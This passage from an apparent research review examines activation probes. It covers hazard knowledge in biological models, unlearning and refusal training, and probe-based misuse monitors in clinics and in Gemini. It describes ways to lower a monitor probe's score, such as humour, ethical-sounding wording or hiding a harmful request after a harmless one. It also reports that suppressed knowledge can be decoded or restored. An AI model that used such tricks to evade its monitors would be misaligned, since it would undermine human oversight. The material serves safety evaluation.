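Perplexity would be 4 for a model that guessed evenly among the four nucleotides and 1 for one that predicted every nucleotide with certainty. When Wei and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on influenza A sequences, its perplexity on those sequences fell sharply within 100 steps, but the probe's best correlation rose by only 5%.

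Perplexity averages over every nucleotide, and many of them may have little to do with virulence, so a model can get much better at predicting influenza sequences without getting better at separating lethal strains from mild ones. Perplexity also measures the model's output probabilities, which the probe bypasses. High perplexity on the excluded viruses, which Evo 2's developers used as one measure of risk, therefore doesn't show that the activations lack information about virulence.

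A second experiment compared how well probes and outputs predict the effects of mutations on viral proteins. Evo 2's output probabilities had an average rank correlation of 0.034 with laboratory measurements. A probe reached 0.159, similar to a protein model trained without the filter. By the same normal approximation, a rank correlation of 0.159 means ordering about 55% of pairs correctly. However, the probe was fitted to 5,600 labelled mutations, 400 from each of the 14 test datasets, while the output score used no labels. Wei and colleagues call the correlations modest and say their findings don't directly show a real-world threat.

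### Screening DNA for resistance and virulence genes

The same kind of probe could help public health teams. In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) wanted a low-compute first check for worrying bacterial genes in samples that contain DNA from many organisms.

| Task | Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Antimicrobial resistance | Linear | 0.888 |
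| Antimicrobial resistance | Attention | 0.977 |
| Antimicrobial resistance, simulated short reads | Linear | 0.898 |
| Bacterial virulence | Linear | 0.833 |
| Resistance label of the prompt behind a generated sequence | Linear | 0.599 |

Both kinds of probe compute a score $z_i$ for each of the $n$ nucleotides in a stretch of DNA and combine them into one score:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i z_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i = 1$$

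The linear probe gives every nucleotide the same weight, $\alpha_i = 1/n$, while the attention probe learns to weight nucleotides differently depending on the input. Each resistance gene came with up to 2,000 nucleotides of surrounding DNA on either side. A typical gene in the study had around 1,000 nucleotides, so it might make up only a fifth of the sequence. Much of the attention probe's lead may therefore come from giving the surrounding DNA less weight, rather than from using more information about the gene itself.

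The resistance result is the best controlled. Guntoro and colleagues paired each resistance gene with another gene of similar length and chemical composition from the same genome, and tested the probes on genomes not used in training. For virulence, they matched genes by species, but the virulence genes and the harmless ones came from different databases. As in the triage study, a probe could therefore score higher by detecting which source an example came from.

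The 0.599 is hard to interpret because another model generated those sequences, and the labels recorded only whether its prompt was associated with resistance. The sequences themselves might not confer resistance, so a low score could mean that the probe failed or that there was nothing to find.

Different bacteria can carry closely related resistance genes, so a probe tested on new genomes may still be tested on genes similar to those in its training data. In *VFUSE*, Yu and Olson (2026) measured how much relatedness can inflate a probe's score. They probed RFdiffusion3, which designs proteins, and RoseTTAFold3, which predicts protein structures, using 275 hazardous proteins paired with harmless ones of similar length. They scored each probe on random splits and on splits that kept evolutionarily related proteins together.

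| Model and block (layer) | Probe input | AUROC, random split | AUROC, relatives kept together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion3, block 6 | Activations | 0.722 | 0.592 |
| RFdiffusion3, block 8 | Activations | 0.785 | 0.718 |
| RFdiffusion3, block 12 | Activations | 0.863 | 0.763 |
| RFdiffusion3, block 12 | Sparse autoencoder features | 0.877 | 0.817 |
| RoseTTAFold3, block 16 | Activations | 0.776 | 0.776 |

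At block 6, keeping relatives together removed more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. At block 16 of RoseTTAFold3 it made no difference, so the inflation from separating relatives has to be measured for each model and layer. The autoencoder's lead of 0.054 at block 12, which Yu and Olson highlight, could be chance, because the scores had standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.14 across folds.

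Even with the stricter split, a probe could score well partly by detecting viral origin, because the hazardous set included viral proteins while the researchers excluded proteins with viral keywords from the harmless set. The design model also started from a slightly distorted structure of each protein, so the probe tested whether the model's activations distinguish hazardous from harmless proteins it was given, which is easier than designing a hazardous protein from nothing. In preliminary experiments, steering had no effect on the predicted virulence of the designs.

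### Language models after unlearning

In 2024, Li and colleagues used probes to check whether their unlearning method, CUT, had removed knowledge or only hidden it. CUT fine-tunes a model so that its activations on hazardous text move towards those of a "novice", while its activations on ordinary text stay close to their original values. It lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

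Li and colleagues then trained a linear probe at every layer to predict which of the four options was correct, using half the biology and cybersecurity questions for training and the other half for testing. The probes did only slightly better than chance. They concluded that CUT had substantially altered the model rather than merely masking the information.

This probe tests whether the model has worked out which option is correct, which is narrower than testing whether it still stores the facts. The correct letter is B for one question because of a fact about viruses and for another because of a fact about laboratory methods, so the probe can decode "B" only if the model has already compared the options with what it knows. If CUT disrupts that comparison, the probe will fail even if the facts remain in the weights. The probe's failure after unlearning also means little unless the same probe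 does well on the original model.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, compared with 29.3% for the unlearned Zephyr. This suggests that CUT did disrupt how the model handles these questions, so its low score may reflect a general failure on questions that look hazardous, as well as any missing knowledge.

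*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) used a more powerful probe, a decoder trained at each layer to write the supposedly forgotten answers in free text from the activations instead of choosing a letter. The paper tested several unlearning methods on three benchmarks, including WMDP, and concluded that current methods mainly stop the information from reaching the output rather than erase it from the activations.

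Writing an answer is closer to what an attacker wants than choosing a letter on a multiple-choice test. But a decoder trained on examples of the forgotten material can learn some of that material from the examples. Training the same decoder on a model that had never seen the material would show how much the decoder contributes.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. They also scored each multiple-choice answer separately, without showing the alternatives, to stop the models from exploiting patterns in the options. Under this scoring, the models trained without those documents did no better than chance. These models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the kind of text removed from their original training data.

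Their most useful test for hidden knowledge was to train the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text. They did this with the filtered models and with models that had undergone circuit breaking, a method that changes activations on harmful text so that they no longer resemble the original ones. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their scores on the biology questions, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The Wikipedia text wasn't about biology, so it is unlikely to have taught the models the answers, and the circuit-broken models had probably kept the knowledge in their weights.

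Circuit breaking aims to erase linearly encoded information about harmful text from the activations. A linear probe might therefore find little, even if a small change to the weights could restore the model's harmful answers. A probe tests only what the activations contain on the inputs it is given, so an evaluator worried about open-weight models also needs to test whether further training restores those answers.

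The results for the filtered language models need not contradict those for Evo 2, where a probe found useful information despite filtering, because the tasks differ. A language model has to learn a particular fact from some document, and training a probe on labels for other facts won't supply it. Evo 2 can learn general patterns in DNA from permitted organisms, and a probe trained on measured examples can then relate those patterns to virulence. Filtering may therefore work better against facts that a model must memorise than against properties that people can predict from general patterns.

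Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer. They note that the user would also have direct access to a search tool that could find such a passage, which limits how much the model adds.

### Knowledge behind refusals

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied questions that models often refuse, such as what the average IQ of people in an occupation is. They gave three models a neutral sentence that only named a country, occupation or person, and fitted probes to predict the number each model would give if it answered. For the largest model, Gemma-2-9B, most correlations for occupations were around 0.7, and some exceeded 0.9. Correlations were significantly lower for the two smaller models,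 although many were around 0.6.

These probes decoded the models' own estimates, and Shrivastava and Holtzman stress that they have no true values to compare with those estimates. Many of the questions are contested or ill-defined. The results show that refusal training can leave an estimate readable in the activations, but not whether the estimate is right. A single number per occupation is also far simpler than a technical procedure.

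The predictions also correlated with the models' choices when the models were asked which of two occupations or countries ranked higher. The paper presents this as evidence that the models use the information, but showing that would require intervening on the activations.

Yang, Yan and colleagues (*DANGERLENS*, 2026) compared models that refuse equally often but have different training histories. They trained one copy of each of three small Qwen1.5 models directly on safe answers, and a second copy on 1,000 harmful examples and then on the same safe answers. Afterwards, both copies of each model almost never complied with harmful requests.

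The researchers translated activations from the middle and later layers into lists of the 20 most likely words, and a language model counted the words that named a harmful goal or a means to it. This readout isn't a trained hazard classifier, so it has no AUROC. Lists from the copies with harmful training contained more such words on average, but the largest average difference was only about 0.1 words per list.

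The difference may partly reflect how the two copies phrase their refusals. The researchers read the activations while each copy was writing its own answer, and a refusal can name the thing it refuses, such as phishing. Comparing the copies on identical refusal text would remove this possible cause. The training histories also had a separate effect. When the researchers trained both copies on harmful examples again, the copies with earlier harmful training became unsafe faster.

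### From decodable to actionable

Someone who wants to use technical knowledge needs much more than a decodable label.

| The information must be | What this requires | Why a probe's score doesn't establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every step and quantity the task needs | The probe predicts one property at a time |
| Correct | Statements that hold in the real world | The labels may be wrong, or may be the model's own guesses |
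| Retrievable | A way to get the content without already having the answer | The probe scores items that someone else supplies |
| Usable | A person with the skill, equipment and time to act on it | The probe doesn't test people |

It is hard for a model to give an answer that is both complete and correct. If a procedure depends on 20 facts and a model gets each right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 20 right only about 12% of the time. The real chance of success may be higher, because a person who notices a mistake can ask again or look elsewhere. But noticing a mistake requires some of the expertise the person hoped to get from the model.

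A model can fail to retrieve the right answer even when a probe can identify that answer from the model's activations. For example, Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked some correct answers first that the model never produced.

### A laboratory trial with novices

People may not be able to use a model's answers even when it gives them openly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Participants spent eight weeks working without human guidance on five tasks that together model a virology workflow. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading language models with their safety classifiers switched off.

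The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.759).

So few people succeeded that the trial couldn't rule out a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a halving and a doubling. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was significant either. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that combined the tasks. It estimated that language models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also tended to get further through each procedure.

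The transcripts show that participants got useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but struggled on a task that required analysing sequences and choosing materials. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Participants using the models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the correct materials at a similar rate.

These models were from mid-2025, and later ones may make fewer such errors. But the participants also needed manual skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

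## Using the probe's own score to flag hazards

A clinic could leave the model's answers as they are and alert a nurse whenever the probe's score is high. The failed steering attempts in the triage study aren't evidence against this, because an alarm can work even if the model never uses what the probe decodes. The score only needs to track hazards in new messages, and it can sometimes do that even if the probe relies on a shortcut. For example, a probe that responds to "warfarin" and "ibuprofen" in the same message would catch some real drug interactions, but one that relies on a physician's writing style would fail once patients write the messages.

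But a simple keyword rule could also look for warfarin and ibuprofen, without access to activations. A team that wants to use a probe as an alarm therefore has to test it on new data, at the threshold it will actually use, and against simpler detectors.

### Choosing and resetting the threshold

A team can choose a threshold based on how many false alarms its staff can handle. For example, to flag 1% of harmless messages, the team scores a validation set, separate from the training and test sets, and finds the score that only 1% of its harmless messages exceed. If the set has 10,000 harmless messages, 100 exceed the threshold, and the true false-positive rate could be between about 0.8% and 1.2% because of chance variation. The team then measures sensitivity and specificity once, on the test set.

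Another way is to start from the costs of mistakes. Suppose a missed hazard is $R$ times as bad as a false alarm, and a message has probability $p$ of being hazardous. Ignoring it has an expected cost of $pR$ and flagging it has an expected cost of $1-p$, so the team should flag it when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+R}$$

If a missed hazard is 25 times as bad, the team should flag every message with a hazard probability above 3.8%.

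This rule only works if the scores are calibrated, which means that about 30% of the messages with a score of 0.3 are hazardous, and so on. A probe trained on equal numbers of hazardous and harmless cases gives scores that are far too high where hazards are rare. If nothing changes except the share of hazardous cases, from $\pi_{\text{train}}$ to $\pi_{\text{new}}$, the team can correct the constant in the probe's formula:

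$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{1-\pi_{\text{new}}} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}}{1-\pi_{\text{train}}}$$

If the share of hazardous messages falls from 50% to 1%, the correction subtracts about 4.6 from $b$, which turns a score of 0.90 into 0.08. If the messages change in other ways, the team can use Platt scaling, which fits a new sigmoid to the probe's scores on recent labelled cases.

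The team should also reset the threshold whenever the developer updates the model, since Shire and Kim found that the false-positive rate often at least doubled after an update. Resetting it takes fairly little work because it requires only harmless messages, or a sample of unlabelled messages where hazards are very rare. Checking sensitivity still requires labelled hazards.

### An alarm for high-stakes conversations

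*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for flagging conversations in which a language model's output could have serious real-world consequences, as when a user asks for medical or investment advice. This category is broader than harmful requests, since it also includes questions from worried patients.

GPT-4o wrote the training data, about 8,000 short texts in English, French, German and Hindi. It first generated pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, that shared a topic and the kind of people involved, then wrote a message for each situation. In early attempts, particular words revealed the label, so the researchers used a bag-of-words classifier to find and remove examples dominated by words such as "minor" or "trivial".

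They fitted six types of probe to activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers. One used the average over tokens, another the highest-scoring token, and a third the last token. A fourth averaged the scores in each 40-token window and took the highest average. The softmax probe gave more weight to tokens with high scores, and the attention probe learned the weights separately, like the DNA-screening probe described earlier. The last-token probe consistently did poorly. The attention, softmax and average probes did best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

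The researchers then tested the probes on six datasets from other sources, including medical notes and conversations in which a model uses tools. The attention probe's mean AUROC was 0.916, far higher than a word-frequency classifier's. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the monitors could be used alone where false positives directly affect users.

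Real traffic would probably be harder for the probe. Half of the test cases were high-stakes, and the researchers had removed cases that GPT-4o, the model used to label them, found ambiguous. If 1% of conversations were high-stakes, about 30% of the flags from a probe with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would be correct.

The probe's main advantage is that it needs little computation. The researchers estimate that the attention probe uses about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly a millionth of the 16 billion needed by a monitor with 8 billion parameters. A monitor with 70 billion parameters needs 140 billion. This comparison assumes that the team already runs the probed model and can read its activations. A clinic that pays for answers through a developer's interface usually can't read them.

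Asking the model about the stakes worked about as well as probing it. McKenzie and colleagues gave each model two possible verdicts and used their relative probabilities as a score, so the two methods can be compared fairly by AUROC. For Llama-3.3-70B, this score had a mean AUROC of 0.929, slightly above the probe's 0.916. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.877, slightly below the probe's 0.887. Another table in the paper gives 0.970 and 0.916 for the same prompted models, so these small differences are weak evidence that either method is better. On this task, the probe is useful mostly because it avoids a second run of the model, and there is little sign that it detects anything missing from the model's own answers.

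The attention probe also made mistakes that a reader would not. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same message without the word "emergency". Its score could be lowered by humour, by ethical-sounding language, as in "responsible money laundering", or by placing a harmful request after a harmless one about a trip to Barcelona. The researchers kept two datasets entirely out of development. On the one about mental health, the probes did worse than nearly every language-model monitor, and the researchers don't know why.

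Retraining the probes with just 32 added labelled examples from a dataset's development portion improved them on that kind of conversation, and with more examples they outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers didn't retrain the language-model monitors on the same examples, so the probes may have done better partly because of the additional data.

### Adding a slower second check

A team can set a low threshold for the probe and run a more compute-intensive monitor only on the inputs it flags. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that false-positive rates of 20% to 40% could be reasonable for this first stage. Under the normal curves, a probe with an AUROC of 0.916 would catch about 87% of high-stakes cases at a 20% false-positive rate. If high-stakes cases are rare, the second monitor would process about a fifth of the traffic. It can't catch the other 13% of high-stakes cases,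 because the probe doesn't pass them on.

If the second monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, independently of the probe, only 1% of harmless messages are flagged by both. The second check removes far fewer false alarms if the two detectors make the same mistakes, for example because the word "emergency" sets off both.

The researchers' own experiment instead sent the second monitor the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median, and averaged its score with the probe's. Combining the probe with a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B that read 40% of the conversations worked at least as well as having that model read all of them. Adding a 1-billion-parameter monitor could improve on the probe alone even when that monitor did worse than the probe, so the two seem to make partly different mistakes. No combination beat having the strongest monitor, the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, read every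 conversation.

The median was a sensible choice in that experiment because half of the cases were high-stakes, so the uncertain ones lay near the middle. If only 1% of messages were hazardous, nearly all the messages around the median would be plainly harmless, and running the second monitor on them would be wasteful. McKenzie and colleagues say that they wouldn't recommend this routing rule for a deployed system. They also describe related work at Anthropic by Cunningham and colleagues, who reused a model's activations to detect harmful content and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) and explored such detectors as a first stage of monitoring.

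Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed Google's deployment of probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini. They tested probes for requests related to cyberattacks and found that pairing a probe with a prompted language-model classifier gave the best accuracy while using little compute.

### Long inputs

The same study at Google DeepMind found that existing types of probe performed poorly on inputs much longer than those in training. The common rules for pooling token scores may explain why. Suppose a probe flags a message if any token scores above a threshold, and each harmless token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, independently of the others. A harmless message of 1,000 tokens then has about a 10% chance of being flagged, and a harmless document of 100,000 tokens is almost certain to be flagged.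 Averaging scores over tokens can instead miss a hazard, because a dangerous passage of 50 tokens makes up only 0.1% of a document of 50,000.

Kramár and colleagues designed new types of probe that handle long inputs. They found that generalising to the other changes they tested, including multi-turn conversations and attackers who adapted their prompts to the defence, also required training on varied data. A hospital that fits a probe to single text messages should therefore test it again before applying it to whole patient records.

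### The same message, scored twice

A deployed probe could also flag a message on one run but not on another because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the batch size, which is the number of messages the hardware processes together.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to classify film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not, then changed the batch size and the numerical format. When the probes read the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of their classifications changed, or about one in 1,300. In the most precise format, changing the batch size alone changed none of 201,960 classifications.

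Verdicts changed more often when the probes read text that the model had generated. By the 20th generated token, 2.8% of verdicts differed between runs. The rate was 0.15% where the two runs had produced the same tokens at the positions checked and 12.9% where the tokens differed. Rounding had occasionally changed which token was most probable, so the model wrote a different continuation and the probe read different text.

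AUROC changed by at most 0.05 percentage points on average at any position, because the changes went in both directions and mostly affected cases near the threshold. Most of them also didn't show up in average accuracy, which moved by 0.31 points at the 20th token. A hospital that must explain why the system flagged one patient but not another should therefore save the generated text and the score, or apply the probe only to the patient's message. Khatri warns that safety probes may be more sensitive than these, since they are often used on harder cases and at low false-positive rates.

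### Errors that the model's confidence misses

The probability that a model gives its most likely next token is an easily computed measure of its confidence that requires no probe. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) examined how much a probe adds to this measure. The probes predicted loss, which is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that came next. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence and the length of the activation vector removed an average of 60% of the correlation between the probes' scores and the loss.

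Carmichael then trained probes on Wikipedia text and applied them, without further training, to three models answering three sets of questions, one of them medical. The probe and the confidence measure each flagged 20% of cases. In seven of the nine combinations of model and task, errors caught only by the probe made up 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors. The abstract describes this as about one in eight of the errors that confidence missed, which would be fewer errors.

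Random flags would also catch some errors that confidence misses. If confidence catches a share $c$ of the errors, it misses a share $1-c$, and flagging a random 20% of cases catches a fifth of those on average. As a share of all errors, that is

$$0.2 \times (1-c)$$

Carmichael calculated that for GPT-2 on ordinary text, random flags would catch 13.0% in this way, compared with 14.9% for the probe. The question-answering tests have no such baseline, but the formula implies that random flags would match the reported 10.9% to 13.4% if confidence caught between 33% and 46% of the errors.

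Results from models with almost no remaining signal also suggest that much of the figure is a baseline. In Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation between probe and loss fell to 0.09 after the controls, but on ordinary text the probe alone caught 11.6% of errors at the same flag rate. In Mistral-7B, where the correlation was 0.31, it caught 14.5%.

Together, the two detectors flag up to 40% of cases, so a fair comparison is with the confidence measure alone, with its threshold lowered until it flags as many. Both detectors may fail to help with the most worrying errors, because the probes were close to chance on fluent falsehoods, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.57.

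Carmichael's probes predict errors in general rather than hazards, so a hazard probe might add either more or less information beyond the model's confidence. Still, the differences between models are a warning to anyone who plans to replace a model and keep the alarm. In the Llama family, the 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.29 after the controls, while the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models had 0.09. A team can adjust the threshold if it shifts, but that won't help if the new model's activations no longer carry the signal in a form the probe can use.

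### Sorting 2,000 patient messages

The later study by Basu and colleagues shows how different thresholds would affect the people who read patients' messages. None of its detectors is an activation probe. They include keyword rules, a logistic regression on word frequencies, a classifier on sentence embeddings (vectors that a separate model computes to summarise each message), prompted language models, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The controller's training penalised a missed hazard 25 times as heavily as a false alarm.

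Physicians judged 165 of the 2,000 messages hazardous. We calculated the last column below, which shows the share of hazards that the same number of random alerts would catch.

| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts per 1,000 messages | Hazards missed per 1,000 | Sensitivity of random flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller, "sensitivity-optimized" | 2.4% | 99.7% | 5 | 80.5 | 0.5% |
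| Controller, "reward-optimized" | 93.3% | 8.8% | 914 | 5.5 | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.1% | 86.3% | 153 | 56.0 | 15% |
| Word frequencies, threshold from validation data | 97.0% | 9.3% | 913 | 2.5 | 91% |
| Word frequencies, threshold from test data | 85.5% | 28.2% | 729 | 12.0 | 73% |
| At least two of 13 detectors agree | 93.9% | 12.8% | 878 | 5.0 | 88% |

The two versions of the controller rank messages identically, with an AUROC of 0.561, but one caught 4 hazards and the other caught 154. The version described as tuned for sensitivity caught fewer, so either its threshold transferred very badly from the validation data or the versions' names are misleading. The other version behaved much as expected when a missed hazard is penalized 25 times as heavily as a false alarm, which makes flagging worthwhile above a probability of 3.8%. A detector with no information would assign every message the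 overall hazard rate of 8.25%, and would therefore flag all of them.

Basu and colleagues set two targets in advance. The first, for use without clinicians, was 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which nothing reached. The second was at least 80% sensitivity, with clinicians reviewing every flagged message. They highlight the word-frequency detector, which had 85.5% sensitivity and produced 729 alerts per 1,000 messages, as one way to meet the second target.

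About 9.7% of those alerts were real hazards, barely more than the 8.25% among all messages. For every 1,000 messages received, the probe would flag 729. A clinician who read those would find about 10 more hazards than one who read 729 messages at random, and would miss 12 hazards in the 271 unread messages.

Even this result is probably optimistic, because its threshold came from a search over all thresholds and combinations on the test results. The paper states that no thresholds came from the test set. With the threshold from validation data, the same detector produced 913 alerts per 1,000 messages.

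Adding a second automatic check didn't solve the problem. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed only the messages that the reward-optimized controller had flagged, sensitivity was 29.7%, the same as for Claude alone, and specificity rose only from 87.1% to 87.4%. The controller had flagged 91% of the messages, so reviewing only those saved less than a tenth of the cost of running Claude on all of them.

Agreement between detectors was more useful for deciding what to read first. At least seven of the 13 detectors flagged 120 of the 2,000 messages, and 30 of these, or 25%, were hazardous. Clinicians who read those 120 first would find 18% of the hazards in the first 6% of the messages. A clinic that must read every message could use a probe's score to order its queue in the same way.

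A good probe could greatly reduce the number of alerts. Under the normal curves, a detector needs an AUROC of about 0.88 to reach 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and the best of these detectors had an AUROC of 0.606. If the triage probe kept its AUROC of 0.982 on these messages, it could reach 85.5% sensitivity with about 96 alerts per 1,000 messages. At an AUROC of 0.70, the lower bound we calculated for the real messages in the triage study, it would need about 640 alerts per 1,000 for the same sensitivity.

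A clinic can't measure a detector's sensitivity by reviewing only the flagged messages, because that review leaves out the hazards the detector missed. Clinicians also have to read a random sample of the unflagged messages. In this study, 100 of the messages that the word-frequency detector left unflagged at 85.5% sensitivity would have contained about four hazards. With a better detector or rarer hazards, clinicians would have to read many more messages to find even one.
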